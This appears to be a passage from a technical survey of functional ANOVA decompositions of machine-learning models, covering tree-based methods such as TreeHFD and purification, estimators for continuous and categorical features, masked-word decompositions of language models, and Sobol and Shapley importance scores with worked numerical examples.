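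Missing combinations can also prevent the cancellation. Owen and Prieur give an example with only three possible points, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). If these are equally likely, the function for the pair has the values 3, −3 and −3, which average −1 instead of 0, so it cannot serve as an interaction. Leaving it out loses nothing, because a constant and two main effects can fit any predictor on these three points, and x1x2 is zero on all of them.

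For continuous features between −1 and 1, Ferrere and colleagues replace the signs with Legendre polynomials. These begin with x and (3x² − 1)/2, and each integrates to zero from −1 to 1. For a set S, they multiply one polynomial φ for each feature and divide by the joint density p_S of those features. For a pair, leaving out a constant factor, this gives

ξ_12(x1, x2) = φ_m(x1) φ_n(x2) / p_12(x1, x2)

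where m and n are the degrees of the polynomials, both at least 1. Averaging the product of ξ_12 and any function g(x1) means multiplying by p_12 and integrating. The density cancels, leaving

∫ φ_m(x1) g(x1) dx1 · ∫ φ_n(x2) dx2 = 0

because the second integral is zero. The functions for x1 and for x2 need not be uncorrelated with each other. Their average product still contains p_12/(p_1 p_2), which cancels only under independence.

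Their main theorem states that if the joint density lies between two positive constants, every predictor with finite variance has exactly one expansion in these functions. It also states that f_S is the sum of the terms for S in that expansion. The functions form a Riesz basis, meaning that the mean square of f lies between two fixed positive multiples of the sum of the squared coefficients, so a small change in f cannot cause a large change in the coefficients.

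The proof starts from the ordinary products of Legendre polynomials, in which every predictor has a unique expansion, and multiplies the terms for each set S by 1/p_S. The multiplied terms still depend only on the features in S, so their expansion involves only S and its subsets. One can therefore undo the multiplication step by step, starting with the largest set, much like solving a triangular system of equations. The bounds on the density keep the weights 1/p_S away from zero and infinity. Normal features do not satisfy these bounds, so the theorem does not cover the running example.

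With this basis, computing the decomposition becomes a matter of estimating coefficients, although the densities also have to be estimated from data.

### Interactions that change with the data

x1x2 contains no squares, but its interaction component at r = 0.5 is x1x2 − 0.4x1² − 0.4x2² + 0.3. The same predictor has a different interaction and different main effects in a population with a different correlation. This seems to conflict with the idea that an interaction is a property of the function and correlation is a property of the features. The parabolic main effects can also mislead someone who wants to know what happens when an input changes, and so can the accumulated local effects of x1x2.

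Removing the squares makes the interaction pure. Bénard, following Lengerich and colleagues, calls an interaction pure if it contains no main effects, meaning that its average is zero once either feature is known. The product x1x2 is not pure when r = 0.5, because knowing that x1 is 2 raises its expected value from 0.5 to 2. Part of the product is therefore predictable from one feature, and the constraint assigns that part to the main effects. Bénard connects this with the reluctance principle of Yu and others, which favors a lower-order term whenever it is sufficient.

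High correlation makes the case for this clearer. The product can be written as

x1x2 = ½x1² + ½x2² − ½(x1 − x2)²

When r is close to 1, x1 − x2 is nearly always small, and the predictor is almost additive on real cases. At r = 0.9, the interaction accounts for about 1% of the variance.

All three versions in the table have an interaction, and only its size varies, as with the earlier splits of x1 + x2 + x1x2. In each version, the interaction differs from x1x2 only by constants and functions of a single feature.

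An interaction with a small variance can still be large in unusual cases. At r = 0.9, the constant and the main effects predict about 3.9 for a case with x1 = 2 and x2 = −2, but the predictor returns −4, so the interaction at that point is about −7.9. Such cases are too rare to affect the variance much, but the main effects alone would poorly describe what the bank's model does for an applicant with an unusual combination of income and debts.

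## Computing the decomposition from a trained model

A predictor with d features has 2^d components, and computing even the marginal ones, which are the simplest, requires averaging f over the data. Suppose an analyst wants every component of the bank's model at each of 10,000 applicants. Each value function takes 10,000 predictions per applicant, or 100 million in total. Ten features give 1,022 such value functions, which would take about 28 hours at a million predictions a second. Twenty features would take more than three years.

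Stopping at pairs reduces the twenty-feature case to 210 value functions, which take about six hours to compute. The analyst can subtract the resulting components from f and see how much variance remains. Larger reductions require some knowledge of how the model is built. The hierarchically orthogonal decomposition is even harder to compute, because its components have to be solved for jointly in a system of equations.

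### Trees that share few features

All three versions of the decomposition are linear, meaning that each component of a sum of functions is the sum of the corresponding components of those functions. An ensemble of decision trees is such a sum, so one can decompose each tree separately and add the results. In the marginal and hierarchically orthogonal versions, a tree contributes nothing to the component of a set of features unless it splits on all of them. Features that never appear together in a tree therefore have no interaction component.

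Hiabu and colleagues illustrate the saving with two trees of depth two. The first splits on x1 and x2, and the second on x3, x4 and x5. Treating the ensemble as a single function of five features requires 2^5 − 1 = 31 averages, one for each non-empty set of features to average over. Treating the trees separately requires ten, with 2^2 − 1 = 3 for the first and 2^3 − 1 = 7 for the second. It also requires joint distributions of at most three features instead of five. Treating each path from root to leaf separately can reduce the number further. If the second tree splits first on x3, then on x4 on one side and x5 on the other, no leaf depends on both x4 and x5, so only eight averages are needed.

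The R package glex computes marginal components of every order for boosted trees in this way. Applied to bicycle rental data, it showed that hour of the day and temperature interact more strongly on days off than on working days. A tool limited to pairs would miss this three-way interaction.

The method slows down quickly when single trees use many features, since each additional feature doubles the number of averages. A neural network usually mixes all its features in the first layer, so the method does not help there. It does not help with the conditional decomposition either, because correlated features can have a joint component even if no tree uses them together.

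### Exact averages from the leaves

A decision tree divides the space of feature values into boxes, one for each leaf, and returns a constant in each, so it is possible to average its predictions exactly, without sampling. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a tree has three leaves.

| Leaf | x1 | x2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | up to 0.5 | any value | 10 |
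| B | above 0.5 | up to 0.25 | 20 |
| C | above 0.5 | above 0.25 | 40 |

A case with x1 = 0.8 falls in leaf B or C. Leaf B covers a quarter of the range of x2 and leaf C covers three quarters, so the average prediction is 0.25 · 20 + 0.75 · 40 = 35. For x1 = 0.2 it is 10. The general formula is

F_S(x) = Σ c_l v_l, summed over the leaves l whose limits on the features in S admit x_S

where c_l is the prediction of the leaf and v_l is the fraction of the other features' range that it covers. The overall mean here is 22.5. The main effect of x1 is therefore −12.5 in the lower half of its range and 12.5 in the upper half, and the main effect of x2 is −7.5 up to 0.25 and 2.5 above. The variances are 156.25 for x1, 18.75 for x2 and 18.75 for the interaction, so x1 accounts for about 81% of the total.

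Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, proved this formula and used it to study hyperparameters, the settings that someone chooses before training a model. Their features were the hyperparameters, and their outcome was the performance an algorithm reached with them. Programs that search for good settings keep a log of what they have tried. Hutter and colleagues fitted a random forest, which is an average of many trees, to this log and decomposed the trees. They found that a few hyperparameters accounted for most of the variation in performance, even when there were very many hyperparameters.

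The time to compute one average grows only linearly with the number of leaves. Their largest case had 768 hyperparameters with up to 20 values each, and ten trees with up to 100,000 leaves. The main effects require at most 15,360 averages per tree, but all the pairwise interactions would require up to 118 million, so at this size an analyst has to choose which interactions to examine.

Spreading the features evenly and independently makes sense for hyperparameters, since the analyst sets them rather than drawing them from a population where they may be dependent. But a search program concentrates on promising settings, so the forest may have been trained on few runs in regions that get full weight in the averages. A hyperparameter can also get a large share because its extreme values ruin performance, even if it hardly matters near the best settings. Finally, the shares can include interactions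 that the forest doesn't have, because Hutter and colleagues compute shares for each tree and then average them. Opposite interactions in two trees cancel in the forest's predictions but not in the averaged shares.

van Rijn and Hutter (2018) applied functional ANOVA to the hyperparameters of three learning algorithms on 100 datasets, and found that the trends in which ones matter carried over to new datasets.

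For the bank's applicants, spreading weight evenly would include many impossible combinations of feature values. Replacing v_l with the share of applicants whose other features lie within the leaf's limits gives partial dependence exactly, but it does not give the hierarchically orthogonal components.

### Purifying an interaction table

Lengerich and colleagues compute the functional ANOVA components for any model that is constant within the cells of a grid, such as a tree ensemble, if the probability of each cell is known. Their method, called purification, starts with a table of the model's interaction between two features. It subtracts from each row the row's mean, weighted by the cell probabilities, and adds that mean to the main effect of the feature that labels the rows. This leaves every prediction unchanged. It then does the same with the columns, and repeats both steps until all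 the means are zero.

An example is x1x2, the logical AND of two coins with values 0 and 1. The interaction table starts as the whole predictor, with a 1 where both coins are 1 and zeros elsewhere. If the coins are fair and independent, the row means are 0 and 0.5. Subtracting them leaves column means of −0.25 and 0.25, and subtracting those leaves 0.25 where the coins agree and −0.25 where they differ. All rows and columns now average to zero, so one pass is enough.

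The decomposition takes longer to compute when the coins are dependent, because subtracting the column means changes the row means. The next table uses the coins from the previous section, which agree with probability 3/4, so each row of the two-by-two table gives a weight of 3/4 to the cell where the coins agree and 1/4 to the other.

| Step | Interaction at (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | Main effect of x1 at 0 and 1 | Main effect of x2 at 0 and 1 |
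|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Rows | 0 | 0 | −0.750 | 0.250 | 0, 0.750 | 0, 0 |
| Columns | 0.188 | −0.188 | −0.563 | 0.063 | 0, 0.750 | −0.188, 0.188 |
| Rows | 0.094 | −0.281 | −0.469 | 0.156 | 0.094, 0.656 | −0.188, 0.188 |
| Columns | 0.141 | −0.328 | −0.422 | 0.109 | 0.094, 0.656 | −0.234, 0.234 |
| Limit | 0.125 | −0.375 | −0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125, 0.625 | −0.250, 0.250 |

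The last step moves the mean of the first main effect, 0.375, into the constant and leaves −0.25 and 0.25 as its values. The resulting components match those the explicit formula gave for the same coins. With more features, purification starts with the tables that have the most features and moves their means into tables with one feature fewer, and so on down to the constant.

Lengerich and colleagues bound the number of steps by assuming that the remaining means at least halve at each step. In this example they halve exactly, from 0.188 to 0.094 and then 0.047, because each step multiplies them by the correlation between the coins, which is 0.5 here. For coins that agree in 95% of cases the correlation is 0.9, so the bound cannot hold for strongly dependent features. The first pass moved almost everything in their experiments, which used tables with uniform or random weights.

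Purification can greatly change how a model is interpreted. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees of depth two on California house prices and plotted the interaction of latitude and longitude. Before purification, the most expensive property appeared to be in the Pacific Ocean. Purification moved the high prices around Los Angeles and San Francisco into the main effects, which removed this oddity.

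They also used purification to reinterpret an earlier study of whether random forests can detect interactions between genetic variants. That study compared outcomes such as x1x2, described as interaction only, and x1 + x2 + x1x2, described as synergistic. If x1 and x2 are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, purification gives both outcomes the same interaction, but the main effects are three times as strong in the second. The forests were better at detecting the interaction in the second kind of outcome, which suggests that they detect an interaction more easily when its features also have strong main effects.

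The method needs a probability for every cell, which is a serious limitation. A boosted ensemble may cut each feature in a hundred places, which gives a pair of features 10,201 cells and a triple more than a million, most of them without any data. The analyst must decide what weight to give the empty cells, and the components depend on that decision.

### TreeHFD

Bénard designed TreeHFD to estimate the hierarchically orthogonal components of a tree ensemble from a data sample alone. For each tree separately, it first collects the thresholds at which the tree splits each feature and cuts the feature's whole range at those points. Together, the cuts form a grid whose cells are usually smaller than the leaves. In the tree with three leaves, the thresholds 0.5 for x1 and 0.25 for x2 give four cells, two of which make up leaf A.

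Each component is then constant within the cells of its own grid, so computing it means finding one number per cell. The example has one number for the constant, two for each main effect and four for the interaction, nine in total. TreeHFD considers interactions only between features that occur together in a tree, and by default only between pairs of features.

It chooses the numbers that minimize

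average of (T(x) − Σ f_S(x_S))² + Σ p_A · (average of f_S over the rows in A)²

Here T is the tree's prediction, and the first average runs over all rows of the data. The first part makes the components add up to T. The second part has a term for every component f_S, every feature i in S and every cell A of the grid for the other features in S, where p_A is the share of rows in A. It penalizes f_S when its average over the rows in A is not zero, which is the hierarchical constraint with cells in place of exact values.

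In the example, both parts can be exactly zero. There are four equations for the predictions in the four cells, two for the means of the main effects, and four for the rows and columns of the interaction. One of these ten equations follows from the others, so the remaining nine determine the nine numbers. For larger trees, this is an ordinary least-squares problem with many zeros in its matrix, which standard software solves quickly. Adding the results over all trees gives the components of the ensemble.

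Treating the trees separately keeps the grids coarse enough for most cells to contain data. When a cell is empty, TreeHFD copies the value of the neighboring cell with the most data. But each tree has its own grid, so the constraint holds exactly within a tree but only approximately for the ensemble. Bénard proves that the error is small if the density of the features varies little within each cell.

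For shallow trees, the computing time is proportional to the number of rows and does not depend on the number of features, but it grows exponentially with tree depth. Random forests often have deep trees, so the analyst has to prune the lower splits first, and the decomposition then describes the pruned forest rather than the original.

### Testing TreeHFD

Bénard tested the method on a function with known components. Six standard normal features had a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, and the outcome was

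sin(2πx1) + x1x2 + x3x4

plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The model was an ensemble of 100 boosted trees trained on 5,000 points. Bénard compared TreeHFD with TreeSHAP, which also splits each prediction into main effects and pairs. The table gives mean squared errors, averaged over ten repetitions, with the variance of the true hierarchically orthogonal component for scale.

| Component | Variance of the true component | TreeHFD, error | TreeSHAP, error against the same target | TreeSHAP, error against the marginal component | TreeSHAP, error against the conditional component |
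|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| x2 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| x3 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| x4 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| x5 or x6 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| x1, x2 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| x3, x4 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

TreeHFD's error was less than a tenth of the variance for every nonzero component. This includes the trained model's own error, because the estimates were compared with the components of the true function rather than those of the trees. The model explained 90% of the variance of the outcome. With random forests, TreeHFD was less accurate, and its error for the pair x3 and x4 rose to 0.29.

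The results for TreeSHAP are more surprising. Its theoretical targets are the marginal or the conditional components, but for most components its output is closer to the hierarchically orthogonal ones. The main effect of x2 is an exception. TreeSHAP and the hierarchically orthogonal decomposition both assign zero to features that the trees do not use and weight branches by the training data that reached them, which may help explain this. Bénard leaves a theoretical explanation to future work.

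Although TreeSHAP is closer to the hierarchically orthogonal components, it is not a substitute for estimating them. Its error for the pair x1 and x2 is 0.35, and the component itself has a variance of only 0.45. Its total error stayed at about 1.2 as the sample grew from 1,000 to 10,000 points, while TreeHFD's fell from 0.55 to 0.14. Some of the distance from the marginal components may also come from constants, since the marginal interactions have a mean of 1 in this example and the hierarchically orthogonal ones have a mean of 0.

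Bénard also decomposed boosted ensembles for nine real datasets. Main effects and pairwise interactions left between 0.1% and 3% of the variance of the predictions unexplained. For seven of the datasets, Bénard reports the largest correlation between an interaction and one of its main effects, which ranged from 0.003 to 0.07 with TreeHFD and from 0.13 to 0.85 with TreeSHAP. The small remainder and the low correlations together are good evidence that TreeHFD's components are nearly right. The small remainder alone would prove little, because many different decompositions add up to the same predictions.

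In the California housing data, the interaction of latitude and longitude accounted for 16% of the variance of the predictions under TreeSHAP and 4% under TreeHFD. TreeHFD's main effect of longitude also had a clear peak at the San Francisco Bay Area, which was barely visible in TreeSHAP's. However, TreeHFD describes the model even if the model predicts poorly. On a nutrition dataset, the ensemble explained only 20% of the variance of the outcome, but TreeHFD reproduced 97% of the variance of the ensemble's predictions.

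### Models that are not sums of trees

TreeHFD needs access to the trees, and the model's prediction must be a plain sum of the trees' predictions. Causal forests, which estimate how a treatment's effect varies between people, do not meet the second condition because they pool information from all trees and then divide an estimated covariance by an estimated variance. Patinier, Bénard and Törnqvist (2026), in *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, propose either training boosted trees to imitate the causal forest and decomposing those, or doing the division within each tree and averaging the results. Both methods decompose a substitute for the original forest, since the boosted trees only imitate it and an average of ratios generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Patinier and colleagues prove that the second substitute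 approaches the true treatment effect as the data grow, which matters more to a doctor than the forest's exact output.

A similar idea works for images, where single pixels make poor features. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) first score each image for concepts such as "beak" with a neural network trained on images and text. They then train boosted trees to predict the class from these scores and decompose the trees with TreeHFD. They drop components with a small share of the variance and retrain the model on the remaining concepts. The decomposition shows how the scores determine the predicted class, but not how the network arrived at the scores. If the score for "beak" also responds to feathers, the component for "beak" will include their effect.

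### Categorical features

For categorical features, Ferrere and colleagues solve a linear system with one unknown for every combination of categories, using only the model's predictions. Their program took half a second to compute all components and the resulting SHAP values on a dataset about cars with 1,728 combinations, and 54 seconds on one about nursery schools with 12,960.

Most datasets have far more possible combinations of feature values than rows. For these, the program goes through the basis functions in order, starting with single features, then pairs, then larger groups. It keeps a function only if it is not a weighted sum of those already kept. It stops when the kept functions can represent any predictor on the observed rows, or when it reaches a limit set by the analyst. On a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms with 22 features and about 10^14 possible combinations, it reproduced the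 model almost perfectly in 0.3 seconds using 86 functions, all for the constant and the main effects.

Other models needed much more than main effects. Main effects explained 45% of the variance for a model of the board game Connect-4 and 0.3% for one that classifies poker hands. The poker result reflects the game rather than a fault in the method. A pair or a flush depends on how the cards match, so a single card gives little information about it. For a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits from 784 black or white pixels, 10,000 functions computed in 15 minutes explained 86% of the variance of one output. This required looking for interactions only between neighboring pixels.

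The order of the features can also determine which of them are assigned an effect. In a test with simulated data, x3 was an exact copy of x2, and the predictor was the sign of x1 − x2 + 0.5x3. The program assigned effects to x1 and x2 but none to x3, although the formula uses x3, because it processed x2 first and the functions of x3 then added nothing new. If the two columns had been in the opposite order, it would have assigned their shared effect to x3 instead of x2.

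### Any predictor with continuous features

For continuous features, Ferrere and colleagues build an estimator on their basis of Legendre polynomials divided by densities. It estimates the density of each set of features from the data, forms the basis functions and fits their coefficients to the model's predictions by least squares. To keep the problem finite, it limits both the number of features in a component, K, and the degree of the polynomials, M. The number of coefficients is then

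Σ C(d, k) · M^k, summed over k from 0 to K

where C(d, k) is the number of sets of k features. With eight features, pairs and a maximum degree of 5, this gives 1 + 40 + 700 = 741 coefficients. With 81 features it gives 81,406, which is more than the 21,263 rows in their dataset on superconductors. For that dataset they used only main effects.

On six datasets, the estimator reproduced 85% to 92% of the variance of the predictions for boosted trees and 88% to 99% for neural networks, using main effects and at most pairwise interactions. The neural network was easier to reproduce on five of the six datasets, probably because polynomials fit smooth curves better than the steps of a tree. These figures are lower than those of TreeHFD, which can use the exact locations of the steps, but the estimator needs no access to the model's internals.

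Dividing by an estimated density is risky where data are scarce. A small error in a density close to zero causes a large error in the basis function, and a density estimated with polynomials can be negative. Ferrere and colleagues present the estimator as a proof of concept and have not yet worked out how its errors depend on the amount of data.

### Imitating a model with small neural networks

In *Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models*, Schmid, Köhler and colleagues (2026) compute the decomposition without using densities. They train a neural additive model, which is a sum of small neural networks that each receive only one set of features, to match the original model's predictions rather than the true outcomes. Overfitting is not a concern because the aim is to imitate the original model as closely as possible.

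The small networks can divide the prediction among themselves in many ways, so a second stage removes the overlap between components of different orders. It starts with the highest-order interactions, finds the part of their sum that lower-order functions can reproduce, and moves that part to those functions. It then repeats this for the next order down. Afterwards, the sum of all components of one order is uncorrelated with the sum of all components of lower orders, a property Schmid and colleagues call stacked orthogonality. The variance of the model's predictions therefore splits exactly into shares for main effects, pairs and so on. They applied the method to a random forest that predicts the biological condition of streams around Chesapeake Bay from land use, climate and other features. The main effects explained 90.8% of the variance of its predictions.

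Unlike the hierarchical constraint, this one requires an interaction of x1 and x2 to exclude whatever any main effect can reproduce, including the main effect of a third feature. In the earlier example where x3 agrees with x1x2 in 75% of cases, the second stage therefore gives x3 the main effect 0.5x3, although the predictor x1x2 never uses x3. The advantage is that the main effects together always form the best additive approximation of the model. The method is suitable for finding out how far a simple model could replace the complicated one, but not for checking whether a model uses a particular feature, such as postcode.

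With many features, there are too many sets of features to give each its own network. Schmid and colleagues then give separate networks only to the effects of interest and use one large network, which receives all the features, to model the rest. The reliability of the components depends on how closely the networks fit the trained model.

### Language models and masked words

A text has no fixed list of numerical features, but one can treat each word as a feature that equals 1 if the word is present and −1 if it is masked by a blank or a special symbol. The predictor is the language model's output on the partly masked text. If each word is present with probability one half, independently of the others, the decomposition is the Walsh–Fourier expansion described earlier for binary features.

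Suppose a model rates how positive the phrase "not bad" is. It gives 0.8 to the full phrase, 0.4 to "not" alone, 0.1 to "bad" alone and 0.5 when both words are masked. The constant is the average of these ratings, 0.45. The coefficients are (0.8 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.5)/4 = 0.15 for "not", (0.8 + 0.1 − 0.4 − 0.5)/4 = 0 for "bad" and (0.8 + 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.1)/4 = 0.2 for the pair. The word "bad" has no main effect because it lowers the rating by 0.4 on its own and raises it by 0.4 after "not".

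Two words have four maskings, but 100 words have about 10^30, too many to run the model on. Each coefficient is an average of the output times a product of features, so one can estimate it from a random sample of maskings. If the output lies between 0 and 1, 10,000 maskings give every coefficient a standard error of at most 0.01. One can use the same sample for all coefficients, but 100 words have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so many negligible coefficients will have estimates above 0.01 by chance.

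Sparse Fourier methods assume that the expansion has only a few large coefficients, and look for these without estimating every candidate. SPEX and ProxySPEX apply these methods to language models. For binary features more generally, Ferrere and colleagues cite 2024 work by Gorji and others that computes SHAP values quickly from a sparse expansion. These methods lose their advantage when the output depends on many small interactions.

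The components also depend on the distribution used for masking. A 100-word text with half its words masked is unlike almost anything people write, so the components describe how the model handles fragments. Masking one word in ten keeps the texts closer to normal but changes the coefficients, because an interaction that appears when half the context is missing may have little effect when most of it is present.

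## Importance as a share of the variance of predictions

Even a short list of components is hard to use for someone who only wants to know which features matter most, so a common solution is to score each feature by how much of the predictions' variance it accounts for. When the features are independent, the variance of a main effect clearly belongs to one feature. The variance of an interaction belongs to several, and the three standard scores differ in how much of it they count toward each.

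### None, all or an equal share

The first-order index of x_i is the variance of the average prediction given that feature:

V_i = Var(E[f | x_i])

Learning the value of x_i alone reduces the variance of the predictions by some amount on average. If the features are independent, this average reduction equals the variance of x_i's main effect, so as an importance score it gives x_i no credit for interactions.

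The total index, which Homma and Saltelli introduced in 1996, is the variance that remains on average once all the other features are known:

T_i = E[Var(f | X_−i)]

Once the other features are known, every component that does not contain x_i is fixed. For independent features, the total index of x_i is therefore the sum of the variances of all components that contain x_i, including the full variance of each of its interactions.

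Owen proposed the Shapley effect in 2014. It borrows a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The features join one at a time, in random order, and each receives the increase in explained variance at the moment it joins:

φ_i = average over all orders of [Var(F_B∪i) − Var(F_B)]

Here B is the set of features that joined before x_i, and F_B is the average prediction given those features. If the features are independent, the variance of an interaction f_S appears only when the last feature in S joins. Each of them is equally likely to be last, so each receives an equal share:

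φ_i = Σ Var(f_S)/|S|, summed over all sets S that contain i

The earlier three-feature example, x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 with independent standard normal features, has five components with variance 1 each. The feature x1 appears in its main effect, x1x2 and x1x2x3, so its Shapley effect is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6.

| Feature | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 3 | 11/6 |
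| x2 | 1 | 3 | 11/6 |
| x3 | 1 | 2 | 4/3 |
| Sum (f has variance 5) | 3 | 8 | 5 |

Of the three scores, only the Shapley effects add up to the variance of f. The first-order indices leave out the two-way and three-way interactions, and the total indices count the two-way interaction twice and the three-way interaction three times. Most users divide all three scores by the variance of f, but the undivided values are easier to check by hand.

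The scores can rank features differently even when the features are independent. In O'Donnell's selection function, the output equals x2 or x3, depending on the switch x1. When the inputs are independent fair coin flips, the function's four components have variance 1/4 each. The switch has a first-order index of 0, a total index of 1/2 and a Shapley effect of 1/4. The other two features each have 1/4, 1/2 and 3/8. The total index ranks all three features equally, the Shapley effect ranks the switch last, and the first-order index makes it look irrelevant. An analyst who fixed the switch at one value because its first-order index is 0 would change half of the predictions for which x2 and x3 differ.

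### Estimating the indices

None of these scores requires computing the components. Huang and Joseph (2024), in *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices*, write out a formula based on work by Jansen that estimates the total index from pairs of predictions:

T_i = ½ E[(f(x) − f(x′))²]

The cases x and x′ agree on every feature except x_i, which is drawn twice. The formula works because half the average squared difference between two independent draws of a quantity is its variance. In the three-feature example, redrawing x3 changes the prediction by (x3 − x3′)(1 + x1x2). Both factors have an average square of 2, so the formula gives ½ · 2 · 2 = 2, as in the table.

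For the first-order index, one instead keeps x_i and redraws all the other features. The covariance of the two predictions is then V_i, because they share only x_i. With N base cases, standard designs estimate both indices for all d features from N(d + 2) predictions. For 20 features and 10,000 cases, this requires 220,000 predictions, which a trained model can usually make in seconds.

When features are dependent, the new x_i must be drawn from its distribution given the other features. For the function x1x2, where x1 and x2 have correlation 0.5, drawing the new x1 from the whole population, as permutation importance does, would give 1.25 instead of the correct 0.75.

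Shapley effects take more computation because they involve the explained variance of every subset of features. Song, Nelson and Staum (2016), in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, made the calculation practical with a Monte Carlo algorithm that samples random feature orders instead of going through every order. The algorithm takes the value of a set to be the variance left when all features outside the set are known, rather than the variance explained by the set, which gives the same Shapley effects. A few draws are enough to estimate this remaining variance without bias, and Song and colleagues recommend three.

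Computing Shapley effects still takes many function evaluations. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, used 730,000 for a standard test function with three features, whether they went through all six orders of the features or sampled orders at random. Ten features have 3,628,800 orders, so sampling is the only practical option. When each evaluation is slow, as in engineering simulations, Iooss and Prieur replace the function with a fast approximation. An approximation built on 200 runs gave satisfactory estimates, but precision fell quickly with fewer runs. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, list several newer shortcuts, including better ways of sampling the orders and using random forests to estimate the many conditional averages.

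### When features share information

All three scores remain well defined when features are dependent, but they are no longer made up of component variances alone. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that covariances between components then distort the variance a set of features explains beyond its subsets, so it no longer equals the variance of a single component. The scores are easier to understand by the order in which features join the set. The first-order index is the explained variance a feature adds when it joins first, the total index is what it adds when it joins last, and the Shapley effect is the average over all orders.

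For f = x1x2 with standard normal features and correlation 0.5, the first-order index of x1 is the variance of its conditional main effect, 0.5. Once x2 is known, x1 has a variance of 0.75, so the prediction has a variance of 0.75x2². The total index is the average of this variance over x2, 0.75. The Shapley effect is the midpoint of the two indices, 0.625, which is half of f's variance of 1.25.

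At a correlation of 0.9, the order reverses, with a first-order index of 1.62 and a total index of only 0.19, although the total index is supposed to include the first-order effect plus interactions. This happens because the two features now carry much of the same information. The first-order index counts all of that information toward x1 because x1 is added first, while in the total index x1 is added last, after x2 has already supplied most of it.

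The predictor f = x1 shows this without any interaction. When x1 and x2 have correlation r, Iooss and Prieur give x1 a first-order index of 1 and a total index of 1 − r². They give x2, which f does not use, a first-order index of r² and a total index of 0. At r = 0.9, the total index of x1 is 0.19, because x2 predicts 81% of the variance of x1. The Shapley effects are 0.595 for x1 and 0.405 for x2, so they assign about two fifths of the variance to a feature that the model does not use.

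With two features, the difference between the first-order and total index is the same for both:

V_i − T_i = Var(F_1) + Var(F_2) − Var(f)

Shared information between features raises the first-order index relative to the total index, and interaction lowers it, so the two effects can cancel. For x1x2 this happens at a correlation of about 0.577, where both indices equal 2/3 for each feature and each index sums over the two features to the variance of f, 4/3. A sum of two independent features would give the same pattern, although f is a pure product. Comparing first-order and total indices is a common test for interaction, but it is reliable only when the features are independent. The Shapley effect does not solve this problem because, as Monteiro and colleagues note, it cannot separate interaction from dependence either.

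With more than two features, the Shapley effect can lie outside the range between the first-order and total indices. Iooss and Prieur give the example x1 + x2x3, where x1 and x3 are correlated and x2 is independent of both. At a correlation of 0.7, x3 has a first-order index of 0.49, a total index of 0.51 and a Shapley effect of 0.58. Adding x3 increases the explained variance most when x2 is already included but x1 is not, because the increase then includes both the interaction with x2 and the information x3 shares with x1.

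### The case for Shapley effects

Song and colleagues found that first-order and total indices, even when read together, can misjudge the importance of dependent features. Owen and Prieur argue that the Shapley effect avoids the conceptual problems of the alternatives. It requires only that f have finite variance, so it exists even if some combinations of features never occur. It also can't be negative, because learning another feature never reduces the explained variance. For x1 + 2x2 with correlation −0.75, the Shapley effects are 17% and 83%, whereas the covariance shares were −25% and 125%.

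The rule is also the only one that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the whole; two features that add the same amount to every set receive the same share; a feature that adds nothing to any set receives nothing; and the shares for the sum of two value functions are the sums of the shares for each. These conditions concern explained variance rather than the model's formula, so x2 can receive a share even though the model doesn't use it. This feature adds nothing once x1 is known, but it explains 81% of the variance on its own.

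Owen and Prieur also point out that replacing income with its logarithm, or making any other reversible change to a single feature, does not change any Shapley effect, and that two features that determine each other exactly receive equal shares. They consider equal shares reasonable even for 1,000,000x1 + x2 with x1 = 1,000,000x2, where x1 has both the larger coefficient and the larger spread, because the same predictor can be written as a function of either feature alone.

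### Copies dilute importance

Verdinelli and Wasserman (*Feature Importance*, 2023) consider it a serious defect that identical features share importance equally. They study how an outcome depends on features in a population, but the same algebra applies to a trained predictor. If f = βx1, where x1 has variance 1 and is one of d identical columns in the data, each column has a Shapley effect of β²/d, so every column looks unimportant when d is large enough.

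This dilution can change a ranking. Let f = 2x1 + x2 with independent features of variance 1, so that the Shapley effects are 4 and 1. Adding nine copies of x1 to the dataset reduces the effect of x1 to 0.4 and leaves that of x2 at 1, so x2 now ranks first even though the predictions have not changed. Dilution also undermines Iooss and Prieur's recommendation to treat a feature with a Shapley effect near zero as having no significant influence. Discarding every feature below 0.5 in this example would remove x1 and all its copies, which together account for four fifths of the variance.

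The opposite error is possible too. Suppose that f adds up nine identical features with variance 1 and ignores a tenth copy. The variance of f is 81, and the ignored copy receives a tenth of it, 8.1. (Verdinelli and Wasserman's formula for this case gives about 100, which is more than the whole variance.)

They also question whether conditions written for teams apply to features. Most subsets of features predict badly, and they see no reason why a score should depend on those subsets, or why importance scores should add up to any particular total. In their view, a Shapley effect of 7.2 has no direct meaning, whereas the total index has one, because it is the increase in mean squared error when the best predictor cannot use the feature.

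But the total index handles copies even worse, since it is zero for x1 and for each of its copies. Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore divide the index by the average variance of x_i given the other features. For f = x1 with correlation 0.9, this gives 0.19/0.19 = 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. For any linear predictor, this ratio equals the squared coefficient. With exact copies it is 0/0, which they regard as the right answer, because no one can then tell from the data how much each copy matters.

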